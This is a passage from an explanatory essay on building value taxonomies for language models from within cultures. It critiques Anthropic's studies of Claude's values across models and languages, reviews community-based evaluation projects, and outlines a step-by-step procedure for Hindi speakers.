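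This test is easy to pass because a label such as "helpfulness" is hard to reject for almost any conversation with an assistant, and the reviewers could see the model's reasoning. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether two people would independently choose the same terms. This matters more here than it would for a questionnaire, because the categories are built from the terms. If one person writes "respect for elders" where another writes "politeness", the resulting taxonomies will differ, even though both labels would probably pass the review.

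Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their data cover one company's models over a short period, and that the method works only after a model has users. Another limit is that Claude labelled conversations with Claude. Anthropic trains its models to be helpful, so the labeller may be inclined to find helpfulness, though it may also recognise what guided a reply better than an outsider would. The researchers found that many of the values fit Claude's training goals of being helpful, harmless and honest, and took this as a sign that the training generally works. Because the labeller had similar training, this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

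### 339 values and four axes

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026) manually grouped the 3,307 terms into 339 broader values, because comparing models on thousands of values one at a time is impractical. It then sampled 309,815 conversations on subjective tasks, split equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, or about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

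A Claude model marked each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. It labelled the user's values the same way and recorded the task and topic. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, a news article on the study, identifies the labeller as Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models being compared.

The researchers controlled for task, topic and the user's values, so that a model would not look warm just because people brought it sadder problems. The usual way to do this is to subtract the value expected for that type of conversation from the value observed. For example, if "encouragement" appears in 40% of career-advice conversations, one that contains it scores +0.6 on encouragement and one that lacks it scores −0.4.

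Dimensionality reduction, a family of methods that includes principal component analysis, then produced four axes based on which values tend to appear together or exclude each other.

| Axis | Leading values at the first end | Leading values at the second end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Accommodation, adaptability, respect for preferences | Responsible communication, responsible guidance, harm reduction |
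| Warmth vs. rigor | Positive framing, warmth, encouragement | Rigor, accuracy, transparency |
| Depth vs. brevity | Nuance, depth and substance, critical thinking | Brevity, respect for preferences, compliance |
| Candor vs. execution | Intellectual honesty, intellectual humility, transparency | Results orientation, optimization, action orientation |

According to The Decoder, the four axes capture about 15% of the variation that remains after the controls. If the 339 values were unrelated and varied equally, any four axes would capture only 4/339, or about 1.2%, so the axes reflect a real pattern, but they miss most of the differences between conversations. Each axis also depends more heavily on a minority of the values, since roughly 250 to 280 of the 339 contribute less than the average.

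The axes are less neat than their names suggest. Accommodation and respect for preferences help define both deference and brevity, and transparency helps define both rigor and candor. The Decoder also reports that only the first two axes have truly opposing ends. Warmer conversations tended to show less rigor, but a conversation could show both depth and brevity, or both candor and execution.

The differences between models are small. Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 towards deference, a gap of 0.38. If positions follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 is more cautious than a random one with Sonnet 4.6 about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the models were the same. Opus 4.7 also leans towards depth (0.23) and Sonnet 4.6 towards warmth (0.17). Anthropic says these profiles match how users and its own staff describe the models,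 and takes this as evidence that the method measures something real. The Decoder objects that a match with Anthropic's own descriptions is not an independent check.

### Warmer in Hindi, more rigorous in Russian

The same axes served to compare languages. The languages differed most on warmth vs. rigor and on candor vs. execution.

| Axis | Furthest towards the first end | Furthest towards the second end |
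|---|---|---|
| Deference vs. caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth vs. rigor | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth vs. brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candor vs. execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

In Hindi and Arabic, Claude's warmth was mostly polite language, humour and praise for the user's ideas and work. In English and Russian, Claude more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of how good it is.

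Anthropic does not know what causes the differences. Some languages have far more training data than others, and training a model to express consistent values may work better where data is plentiful. The kind of text also varies between languages, and data with a lot of professional writing may lead Claude to express different values. Users may also differ from one language to another. The study controlled for what they asked and which values they expressed, but Anthropic lists age, profession and region among the factors that might still affect Claude's replies.

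English is at the extreme on three of the four axes. This could be because English data is plentiful, or simply because an English list of values describes English conversations best.

Anthropic is also unsure whether the variation is desirable. Claude may be following the different conversational norms of each language's speakers, or it may be further from its intended behaviour in some languages. Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Anthropic wants the model to have, doesn't specify how they should vary by language. In *One Model, Many Personalities*, hilaryan (2026), a product manager for multilingual software, thinks both explanations are partly true. She argues that imposing English-style rigor on every language would itself be a bias, but that some of the variation almost certainly comes from the text that happened to be available for training. She thinks telling the two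 apart takes people who know each language and market.

The labeller could also cause part of the pattern. If Sonnet 4.6 marks warmth more readily in Hindi text than in English text, Hindi replies will score as warmer even if they are not. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested this on 800 conversations translated into eight languages. The idea is sound, because a fair labeller should give a conversation and its translation the same labels. However, a translation may lack the polite formulas or jokes that a native speaker would expect, and the labeller might misread those. Anthropic did not rule out that some bias remains.

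As with biased questionnaires, the large sample doesn't help. With about 15,500 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations between two languages would be statistically significant.

### One list for 20 languages

The Anthropic studies bring in very few outside concepts compared with the other projects that have derived value categories for language models. Users supplied the situations, and the labeller described the replies in its own words. Huang and colleagues say they worked from observation partly to reduce cultural and ideological bias.

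Nevertheless, the terms are not emic for most of the people in these conversations, because no Hindi or Arabic speaker said which distinctions matter in a reply. It is also hard to call them the model's own, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet labelled transcripts on researchers' instructions. Its role was closer to that of the outside observer in Pike's parliament example than to that of the members.

The 2025 sample was not limited to English. The paper gives the size, dates and models of its samples but not the share of each language, so readers can't tell how much Hindi or Arabic conversations contributed. Since the sample followed the site's normal traffic, widely used languages probably supplied most of the terms. The labels were short English keywords regardless of the conversation's language, and the authors admit that these may underrepresent the perspectives of other cultures.

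The 2026 study gave each language equal weight, but only after the list of values was complete. Sonnet 4.6 could mark each of the 339 values as present or absent, but could not add new ones. A reply in Korean might follow a rule about how juniors should address seniors, and Sonnet 4.6 would have to record this as an existing value, such as "respect for preferences", or leave it out. The list also came from conversations with older models, so it may lack terms for things that only newer models do.

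The main report describes one set of axes for all 20 languages and gives each language's position on them, but it does not state whether the Hindi or Russian conversations alone would produce the same axes. Pooling can hide a pattern that is strong in one language. Suppose two values have a correlation of .6 in Indonesian and are unrelated in the other 19 languages. If both values are equally common in every language, the pooled correlation is the average of the 20, or .6/20 = .03, and no axis will reflect the Indonesian pattern. Opposite patterns in two languages would also cancel out.

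It is unclear whether warmth and rigor exclude each other in every language. A Russian speaker may well regard a frank list of faults in someone's business plan as friendly. If replies in Russian often combine criticism with signs of care, a single score on an axis from warmth to rigor describes them badly.

Anthropic could test this with the labels it already has by repeating the reduction on each language's 15,500 or so conversations and comparing the resulting axes, for example with Tucker's congruence coefficient. This would be a first step towards measurement equivalence, which a comparison of average positions requires. Good agreement would justify much more confidence in the finding about Hindi and Russian. It would not show that the list is complete, because every language would still use the same 339 English headings.

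In Berry's terms, the shared list is an imposed etic, because the researchers skipped the emic step for each language.

### What a list for one language would add, and what it would cost

A separate list made by Hindi speakers might distinguish respect from closeness. Hindi has three words for "you", *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, and a reply that uses *āp* is respectful but can sound distant between close friends. Polite language is one of the things that made Claude's Hindi replies count as warm. Hindi speakers who sorted the same replies might find plenty of respect and not much closeness. The claim that Claude is warmest in Hindi would then be true on the shared list but misleading to Hindi speakers.

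Local categories may also be missing. When someone asks in Chinese how much money to give at a colleague's wedding, a good answer depends on what the colleague gave before and on what each would then owe the other. Chinese speakers could call this *ren qing*. A labeller working in English would more likely choose "cultural sensitivity" and "practicality", which would also fit advice on tipping in New York.

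The controls can also hide local values. If Hindi speakers mention duties to their parents more often than Dutch speakers do, and Claude responds to those duties, the adjustment for users' values removes that part of the difference. The adjustment makes sense for comparing how Claude treats the same request in two languages, but a description of the values in Hindi conversations as Hindi speakers experience them would have to include that part.

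Giving each language its own list of values makes the languages harder to compare. If the Hindi list has headings for respect and closeness and the Russian list has neither, nobody can tell in which language Claude is closer to its users without also labelling the Russian conversations with the Hindi headings. Doing this for 20 languages would mean labelling every conversation 20 times, and many headings would probably fit no other language. Anthropic would also like to use value profiles to flag unexpected shifts before and after a model's release, and a stable shared list is clearly better for that.

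Privacy also makes a local list harder to build. Speakers of the language can't just read the conversations and sort them, and the rule that discards rare labels removes more when the sample is smaller. These speakers could work with conversations that users have donated, like the 80 in the 2025 check, although people who submit feedback may not be typical. Outsiders could also direct the analysis. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR. In a similar partnership, researchers who speak Hindi could write the labelling instructions in Hindi and have the model answer in Hindi, so the first list of terms would at least be in the users' language.

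## Evaluations that start from cultural participants' own descriptions

No Hindi speaker was asked which distinctions matter in Claude's Hindi replies, but a few research teams have begun asking such questions of the people whose cultures a model describes or serves. Some of this work still consists only of arguments or plans. The most developed part scores AI-generated pictures, and it seems nobody has yet built a list of value categories for language models in this way.

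### Winks, twitches and Korean emails

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out that closing one eye may be a twitch or a wink. A thin description records that the eye closed, while a thick description records its meaning, such as a signal to a fellow conspirator. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz later made thick description a central aim of research on cultures.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply the idea to language models. They object that developers test models against lists of facts and survey values without saying what a good reply would be in a given culture. They propose that developers choose a narrow context (their essay *Taming Cultural Fractals* suggests Indonesian business culture) and then judge replies using interviews, ethnography and user feedback. Since a reply that suits one user's situation may not suit another's,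 they conclude that cultural alignment exists only in particular exchanges and is not a property of a model. Taken strictly, this conclusion would also rule out value profiles, which average over many exchanges.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, tried part of this approach with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. Each participant wrote prompts for an image generator, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore, and commented on the results. They then met in four-hour workshops. The researchers let participants define "good" and "representation" themselves. Accuracy was one of several grounds on which participants judged the images. They also considered whether iconic elements were missing and whether the cultural symbols in a picture belonged together. Automated checks of diversity often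 measure skin tone, which may not be how groups in a particular country tell one another apart. The study produced grounds for judging images but did not score models, and Qadri and colleagues still see a use for "thin" evaluation.

Oh and colleagues argue that no evaluation is culturally neutral, and that this also applies to what counts as a good answer. In Korea, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather, which a benchmark based on English email habits would not credit. A Korean reply that begins with the equivalent of "Good question!" is grammatical but awkward. One Korean user felt a bit offended when ChatGPT switched to informal speech, although the information in the reply may have been good.

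Answering habits, a familiar problem with questionnaires, also affect how people rate models. Oh and colleagues cite research in which Chinese and Japanese raters preferred the middle of a satisfaction scale where Americans readily gave high scores. They offer no new data and chose their examples to make a point. Still, the examples are a reason for caution when scoring models on a heading like "respect", because two cultures may both accept the heading but disagree about which replies meet it.

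### A plan for turning descriptions into value statements

Plum, Lutgen and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning*, propose a procedure that would produce a list of values, but they have not run it.

1. Researchers choose areas of life in which cultures differ, such as family structure or gift-giving. They draw on Hofstede and Schwartz, and on ethnographic and linguistic research.
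2. They use prompts to collect descriptions of the local norms in several languages. For Luxembourg, they might ask how parents talk to young children in Luxembourgish, French, German, Portuguese and English. People who know the culture mark each description as true or not true.
3. The researchers condense the true descriptions into short value statements. Annotators judge whether each statement is true of the culture, how important the value is there, and whether the statement is specific enough to mean something without being too narrow to be useful.
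4. The researchers train a model further on the statements that pass, repeat the original prompts, and see whether people mark more of its descriptions as true.

The three judgments in step 3 assess different qualities. The statement "Parents should love their children" is true and important in Luxembourg, but it is just as true elsewhere, so it isn't specific to Luxembourg. A statement about how many kisses to give when greeting a neighbour could be true and specific without being very important to anyone.

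The descriptions in step 2 apparently come from a model, since step 4 repeats the same prompts on the newly trained model. This is the weak point, because local people can reject what the model writes but can't add a norm that it never mentions. Asking them to write the first descriptions would fix this but take more work. Plum and colleagues also don't specify how many annotators should judge each statement or what to do when they disagree.

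Their attention to language is more unusual. In Luxembourg, French is the language of law but families mostly speak Luxembourgish, so people may answer a question about child-rearing differently in each language.

### What happens to a Thai norm in CultureLens

CultureLens is the October 2026 collection of scenarios that Arif and colleagues used to test models' default advice. Its country profiles come from a website called the Cultural Atlas, and a DeepSeek model turned each norm in them into a scenario with two possible answers. It then assigned each norm between zero and three values from Schwartz's refined list. One record for Thailand looks like this:

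| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Norm from the profile | People generally avoid directly criticising others |
| Scenario | A colleague has just presented a project plan with several errors |
| Answer that fits the norm | Point out the errors indirectly |
| Answer that breaks it | Point out the errors directly |
| Schwartz value | Interpersonal conformity |
| What the value means here | Avoiding harm or offence to others is important |

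The record preserves the behaviour fairly well, including the two answers. But the norm is already an outsider's summary that omits who is criticising whom and whether others are listening. A Thai speaker might explain the behaviour with *kreng jai*, a reluctance to impose on others or cause them discomfort, which is especially strong towards people of higher standing. The label "interpersonal conformity" drops the part about standing and leaves a principle that most people anywhere would accept, including those who think frank criticism is a kindness.

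When models chose between two answers, they picked the right one 82–94% of the time from the value statement alone. When they wrote their own advice, it matched the documented norm in 61–75% of cases, no better overall than when they were given only the country (63–77%). Arif and colleagues conclude that a value shows a model what matters in a situation but not what to do.

One record for Indonesia lists the norm that people do not open gifts as soon as they receive them, and gives its value as "None". Perhaps waiting spares the giver embarrassment or keeps the host from looking greedy. Of the 9,261 records, 5,766 (62%) have no value attached. Some of these norms may be mere conventions, but nobody asked the people who follow them whether they are.

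Three annotators checked a sample of records and rated them highly. Their agreement was .78 overall, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only .63 on whether a scenario reflected its assigned value. They compared the scenarios with the documented norms, so their ratings cannot show whether Thais or Indonesians would recognise the norms as their own.

### Re3Culture's participants and filters

The other October 2026 project, *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), presents Re3Culture, a dataset from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants wrote over 20,000 principles about how people in their culture should behave, such as caring for one's parents, and ranked them by importance. They also answered more than 6,000 questions about concrete situations. For each question, they chose the relevant values from a supplied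 list, added any that were missing, ranked them, and wrote the reply they considered right. They did this separately for their own views and for what they thought their community expected.

The team used imported theories to filter questions before participants saw them. It collected the questions from chatbot logs and existing datasets. An automatic filter kept a question only if it involved values from Schwartz, Hofstede, Inglehart or GLOBE (a cross-cultural study of leadership), if ranking those values differently could change the answer, and if models playing people from different cultures answered it differently. If the models' answers didn't reflect a cultural difference, the filter could drop the question that would have revealed it. Participants then kept only the questions they rated at least 4 for importance, distinctiveness and plausibility.

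The principles are probably the best source in any of these projects for an emic list of values, although participants wrote them to fit sentence templates. Yao and colleagues have not used them to derive new categories. They analysed the answers to the concrete questions by having a language model translate the participants' values back into Schwartz's ten.

Even so, the results count against imported questionnaires. The team took pairs of values that a participant had ranked for a concrete question and checked whether that person's Schwartz questionnaire gave the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the translation into Schwartz's values could account for some of the mismatch, but priorities also shifted with the topic. Self-direction clearly ranked above conformity in questions about personal life choices, but below it in questions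 about law and rights.

Re3Culture also includes two participants who took the same position for different reasons. Both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the participant from Singapore cared about accurate, verifiable information, while the participant from China cared about public safety and social order. A benchmark that recorded only their positions would count them as agreeing.

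Asking people which of two replies they prefer reveals even less about their values. In an older set of conversations about values and controversies, only 11.4% of users' explanations of their choices mentioned agreement with their values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness.

### Participants' criteria that became scores

In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest example of turning participants' own categories into scores. They worked with ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at pictures of objects from their culture or heard descriptions of them. They said which ones could be shown to the public and why, then listed what a good picture must contain.

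The researchers separated the visible features that participants mentioned from the reasons they gave. They dropped contested or minor features and grouped the rest by reason, producing six rubrics with 48 yes-or-no criteria in total. The rubric for a guide cane, which blind people hold diagonally in front of them, excludes wooden walking sticks because participants associated those with sighted people. GPT-4o's rubric for a braille notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. Participants also expressed preferences that could not be looked up in a reference book. For example, braille notetakers often have ordinary keyboards, but blind participants wanted the pictures to show braille ones.

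Sorting features by reason is a small version of what an emic value list needs, since the reasons are close to values.

The team then scored 300 new images from five image models. An image passed only if it met every criterion. A researcher and GPT-4o each applied the rubrics. The last column below, calculated from the team's figures, shows how often a judge that rejected every image would have agreed with the researcher.

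| Object | Passed by the researcher | GPT-4o's agreement | Agreement if every picture fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi (board game) | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam (drum) | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam (racing boat) | 0% | 83% | 100% |

GPT-4o beat a judge that rejects everything only on the guide cane, despite agreement of 78–88%. The rubrics did better when applied by hand, matching the majority of participants on over 80% of the workshop pictures, but the team had used those same pictures to write the rubrics.

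*Back to the Communities* (2025) describes a similar study of image models with participants from eight countries, including Nigeria, Pakistan and South Korea. The participants helped design the criteria. Evaluators wrote down what a picture should and should not include before generating any, so the models' output could not shape their expectations.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is Samiksha, an Indian health benchmark that Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) developed with five civil-society organisations and describe in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*. The organisations explained what people ask and what makes a good answer. Fifteen native speakers then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and 23 people rated the answers of three models. The questions cover local topics such as fasting for a festival and relatives' advice on breastfeeding. But the researchers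 condensed the organisations' advice on scoring into clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, four headings that any research team could have written without that advice.

A Dutch government project instead asked insiders to interpret criteria that others had chosen. According to *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a seven-member advisory board rated ten criteria for language models, and six members gave inclusion the top score. The board then discussed what each criterion meant in practice. On factuality, members decided that a model may fail to answer as long as it is honest about its limits.

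### Objections and replies

Cost is the most obvious objection. Johnson and colleagues admit that a company serving thousands of communities could not run such workshops for each. Samiksha paid its writers 10 rupees per question, so fees for the 810 original and 780 adapted questions came to only about 15,900 rupees. This excludes staff and training, and the civil-society organisations worked unpaid and could spare only a few hours.

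Evaluators can save effort by having people judge a sample and training a model to imitate their judgments. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports a test of this with three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the US. Each organisation first used 400 annotated photographs, grouped under three to five themes of its own, to show how its members want to appear. A community leader then rated up to 300 AI-generated images. The scorers trained on these ratings matched the leaders' judgments significantly better than standard automatic measures did. About 300 ratings were enough to train a scorer, but the scorer for a community that supplied fewer was unreliable.

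Untrained AI judges are a riskier shortcut. In Samiksha, their ratings correlated only about .13 with people's, but .40 with each other's. They gave nearly everything high marks, which by itself limits any correlation but also makes them poor judges. Simulated participants are no better as substitutes for people. Yao and colleagues found that they varied less than real people and mostly resembled adults under 45.

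A small sample is less of a problem for finding categories than for measuring how common they are. If a consideration would occur to one person in five, the chance that at least one of nine participants raises it is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%. If it would occur to one in twenty, the chance is 37%. Interviews with over a thousand people, as in South Africa, would find far more of these rarer considerations. The calculation assumes a random sample, but Johnson and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks.

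People from one culture also disagree with each other. Participants' judgments differed on 33% of the workshop pictures, and the team left out contested criteria, such as whether a guide cane may have red reflective tape. They acknowledge that this can reproduce the dominant view. In Re3Culture, the average difference on the Schwartz questionnaire was .306 between demographic groups within a culture and .354 between cultures. However, people can disagree about scores and still agree about categories. Two people can both think that deference to elders is an important question and answer it in opposite ways. A list can therefore keep a contested heading and report the spread of answers. The community scorers don't report this spread, because one leader speaks for everyone. The leaders consulted their members first, but their scores don't show who was outvoted.

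Descriptions by country can easily become stereotypes. Arif and colleagues say they treat their norms as preferences that vary within countries, yet each record has only one right answer. They also found that models follow almost any norm stated in the prompt. When a prompt named the country but stated the opposite of its documented norm, only 16–43% of the models' advice followed the documented norm, so a mistake in a country profile would probably end up in the advice. Further training raised this to 85–93%, but a Thai user's statement that people in her office criticise each other openly would then look just like the false claims the model was trained to resist.

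Participants can repeat stereotypes too, particularly when they speak for their whole community. Yao and colleagues' simulated participants matched what people thought their community expected more closely than what people valued themselves. This suggests that models have mostly learned a culture's public image, which is a good reason to ask people about their own values.

The last objection, which also applies to giving each language its own value list, is that the results can't be compared. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single assessment that covers many cultures. The assessment's vocabulary comes from existing benchmarks, suggestions by language models, social science and feedback from the research team. Qadri, who led the thick evaluation workshops, is a co-author, so the two approaches are not necessarily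 incompatible. The framework is so far only a design, and its categories are etic.

Local criteria do allow some comparisons. Anyone can rank five image models on the guide cane rubric, and all three of Johnson and colleagues' communities cared whether an object would work and whether it could be mistaken for something else. Comparing scores between communities is much harder, because a picture has to meet every criterion and longer rubrics are therefore harder to pass. If a picture had a 90% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would pass a rubric of five criteria 59% of the time and a rubric of ten 35% of the time.

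## How the cases compare, and a procedure for building a value taxonomy from within a culture

Each of the earlier cases supplies part of a method for building a value taxonomy for language models from the distinctions that speakers of one language make between the models' replies.

| Case | Source of the terms | Who grouped them | What the team scored | Test against imported categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
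| Chinese Personality Assessment Inventory | Chinese novels, proverbs and descriptions of people | Psychologists, then factor analysis | People | Joint factor analysis with the NEO inventories |
| Chinese Value Survey | Lists from Chinese scholars | Factor analysis | Averages for 22 countries | Correlations with Hofstede's dimensions |
| Estonian value words | Dictionary | Factor analysis | People | Correlations with Schwartz's ten values |
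| South African inventory | Interviews in 11 languages | Psychologists, with a check by students, then factor analysis | People | Joint factor analysis with a Big Five questionnaire |
| ValueLex | Models' own lists of value words | Factor analysis, embeddings and GPT-4 | Models at different settings | No joint test |
| Generative psycho-lexical approach | Models' answers, mostly to questions based on human tests and theories | Principal component analysis | Models combined with 21 prompts | Fit and prediction compared with Schwartz's values |
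| Claude's values (Huang and colleagues; Anthropic) | Labels that a Claude model wrote for users' conversations | Clustering and researchers, then dimensionality reduction | Conversations | Matching by name with Schwartz's values |
| Principles from four Asian countries (Yao and colleagues) | Participants' own statements | Nobody yet | Participants' rankings of values | Rankings compared with the same people's Schwartz questionnaires |
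| Rubrics for cultural artifacts | Workshops with three communities | Researchers, by participants' reasons | Pictures | None |

Members of the culture supplied the terms in most of the human cases, but they rarely sorted those terms into groups. The South African team came closest to letting members do the grouping, when students rated how similar the team's clusters were.

The tests in the last column vary in strength. A joint factor analysis can show that local scales form a factor of their own, as the Chinese ones did among students in Beijing and Guangzhou. Matching two lists by name shows only that they contain similar words.

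### Why the scored unit matters

Factor analysis describes variation, so its result depends on whether the researcher scores people, countries, or models. A factor across people shows which traits or values tend to be strong in the same person. The same values can group differently across countries, as harmony and filial piety did in the Chinese Value Survey. When models answer under different prompts, a factor partly shows what the prompts changed.

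A factor found across conversations may reflect differences between requests. Suppose a team counts how often two models express warmth and rigor in their replies to two kinds of request. The counts are invented.

| Model and request | Warmth | Rigor |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, comfort after a quarrel | 80% | 20% |
| Model A, checking a budget | 20% | 80% |
| Model B, comfort after a quarrel | 90% | 30% |
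| Model B, checking a budget | 30% | 90% |

The two columns correlate at −.95, so an analysis of these conversations would produce an axis from warmth to rigor. But averaged over both kinds of request, model A expresses each value in 50% of its replies and model B in 60%. Although model B is both warmer and more rigorous, the two models fall at the same point on the axis.

Anthropic controlled for task, topic and users' values, which would remove this particular pattern. Finer differences between requests remain, such as whether someone who asks for career advice has already made up their mind. Anthropic says that the differences between its models are small beside those between conversations, and its figures show how small. On the axis from deference to caution, the three models sit 0.14 and 0.09 standard deviations towards deference and 0.24 towards caution. Each model supplied a third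 of the conversations, so the share of the variation that lies between models is

$$\frac{0.14^2 + 0.09^2 + 0.24^2}{3} \approx 0.028$$

or about 3%. The axes are therefore the directions in which conversations vary most, and models or languages might differ more on something else.

Anthropic could not have found four axes by comparing three models, because the differences between three points span at most two dimensions. But it had data for 60 combinations of model and language. A factor analysis of the 60 averages, like Bond's analysis of 22 countries, would show which values distinguish languages and models.

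A value that never varies cannot produce a factor, whatever the unit of analysis. If every model addresses Hindi speakers respectfully in every reply, respect will not appear in the results, even if its absence would appall them. Dropping items that nearly everyone agrees with, as the developers of the Chinese inventory mostly did, can also remove the values a community agrees on most, so a team should record these values before it runs any analysis.

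### Steps 1 to 3: speakers and their terms

Suppose a team wants categories for the replies that Hindi speakers get when they ask a language model for advice about family and work.

Step 1 is to choose the community and the tasks. Speaking Hindi is a weak criterion by itself, since Hindi speakers live in Delhi, in villages in Bihar and in London. Yao and colleagues considered nationality, ethnicity, residence, main language, family background and self-described identity together, then sampled across the divisions that matter locally, such as regions in China and ethnic groups in Singapore.

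They also let participants choose the situations to write about, within a fixed list of 15 topics and over 100 subtopics. Participants in Singapore chose religion and politics about two percentage points more often than the average for the four countries, and those in China chose family about one point more often. These gaps are small, but the groups also picked different situations within some topics, and a team that chose all the situations itself would miss these differences.

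In step 2, speakers judge real replies in their own language. The team could give the same request to several models, show a speaker three of the replies, and ask which two are most alike and what sets the third apart. Linguists similarly ask speakers whether swapping two sounds makes a different word. A speaker who says that one reply sounds like a government office has drawn a distinction that the team did not suggest.

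The team should record whole statements as well as single words, because people often express values as rules. In *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of Values, Agendas, and Observations*, Friedman, Benkler and colleagues (2024) trained models to extract observations, evaluations, and agendas (statements of what people should do) from texts. From interviews with mothers in India about feeding newborns, the system extracted the belief that colostrum, the first breast milk, is dirty. Few general value surveys would ask about that. People can agree or disagree with each statement, so it can later become a questionnaire item.

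Interviewing can stop when new people no longer add new distinctions. Sakaguchi, Sakama and Watari (2025), in *Evaluating ChatGPT in Qualitative Thematic Analysis With Human Researchers*, found no new themes after the 27th of 30 interviews about "sacred moments" in Japanese hospitals. The rule depends on the interviewer noticing distinctions, because someone who hears two as one will stop too early.

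In step 3, speakers group the terms by consensus. Each speaker sorts cards labeled with the collected terms into piles, and the team counts how many speakers put each pair together. If 15 of 20 speakers do, the pair has a similarity of .75. Speakers then discuss the unclear cases and name the piles.

They might end up with two headings that would blur together in English: *apnapan*, the feeling of being treated as one of someone's own people, and *lihaaz*, the restraint one shows out of regard for someone, especially an elder. Requiring strict consensus removes distinctions that only a minority draws, as it did in the rubrics for cultural artifacts, so the team should keep contested headings and report how many speakers recognised each one.

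### Steps 4 and 5: scoring rules and agreement

Step 4 turns each heading into a rule that another speaker can apply. For *apnapan*, the rule might give two points to a reply that takes up the user's worry as a relative would, one to a reply that does so only in passing, and none to a reply that merely praises the user politely. Each rule needs local examples, including near misses.

Detailed written rules can greatly improve coding agreement. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how 60 language models behave when a user pushes them, six automated coders agreed with the researcher's labels at .84 to .91 with a detailed codebook and at .68 to .81 with simpler rules. Examples also keep coders from applying a category too broadly. In *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, van den Berkmortel (2026) tightened his definitions after GPT-5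 applied a code about support for nurses to the hospitality industry.

Rules don't replace local knowledge, however. In *Cultural Alignment and Biases in Qualitative Coding*, six trained researchers from China, India and the United States applied the same codebook to 200 observations of students in an American learning game. Agreement was high among coders from the same country and low between countries. Hindi speakers should therefore do the scoring, and the team should calculate their agreement separately from that of any outsiders.

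Step 5 checks agreement. Percentages mislead when a category is very common or very rare, so researchers usually report kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each find respect in 90% of replies and agree on 90% of them. Then *pₑ* is .9 × .9 + .1 × .1 = .82, so kappa is .08/.18, or about .44, much lower than the 90% raw agreement.

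The team should calculate agreement before the raters discuss their differences. In *Conduct Under Pressure*, agreement among three people rose to .79 after one person ruled on the disagreements, and the paper acknowledges that this figure largely measures how consistent that person's rulings were.

Scoring the imported categories in the same way helps make the comparison fair. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026), six experts named the main Schwartz values in 12 long interviews from China, and their agreement was only .39. If raters agree on *apnapan* at least as well as they do on Schwartz's values, moderate agreement is no reason to drop it.

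The team checks consistency separately by calculating Cronbach's alpha, which requires several questions for each heading. Low alphas were a recurring weakness of the Chinese inventory's short scales.

### Steps 6 and 7: factors and a joint analysis

In step 6 the team looks for factors. If the aim is to compare models, every model must answer the same requests. With ten models and 40 requests, speakers score 400 replies. For each request, the team then subtracts the average score of the ten replies from each reply's score, so requests that call for warmth no longer raise the correlation between warm qualities.

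The remaining variation is between models and between individual replies. Ten models is a small sample, and their averages can differ in at most nine dimensions. The generative psycho-lexical approach solved this problem by adding prompts that tell models how to behave, most of them based on Schwartz's values. Speakers of the language could write these prompts instead, for example by telling a model to answer like an elder sister.

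This step can also correct the card sorting. Speakers sort by meaning, but two qualities with different meanings may nearly always occur in the same replies, and the team may then want one score for both. The team should still keep both headings in the list if speakers insist on the difference, because a future model's replies may show one quality without the other.

In step 7, speakers also score the 400 replies on an imported list, such as Schwartz's ten values, and the team analyses both sets of scores together. Daouk-Öyry and colleagues combine standard and local methods in personality research, partly to separate shared components from unique ones, and call this approach "GloCal". If *apnapan* loads only on a factor with benevolence, the imported heading is probably enough. If it forms a factor with other Hindi terms on which no Schwartz value loads, it may be a value that the imported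 list lacks.

The team should report solutions with different numbers of factors, because the Chinese interpersonal relatedness factor depended on how many factors the analysts kept. It should also mix the Hindi and Schwartz items in one questionnaire, because the different layouts of the two South African questionnaires may have contributed to the separation between them.

### Step 8: a worked example of incremental validity

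A separate factor may still not help predict anything. The outcome in step 8 should matter to speakers and come from people other than the raters. Anthropic suggests interviewing users about their trust in Claude and relating their answers to its value profiles. The figures below are invented.

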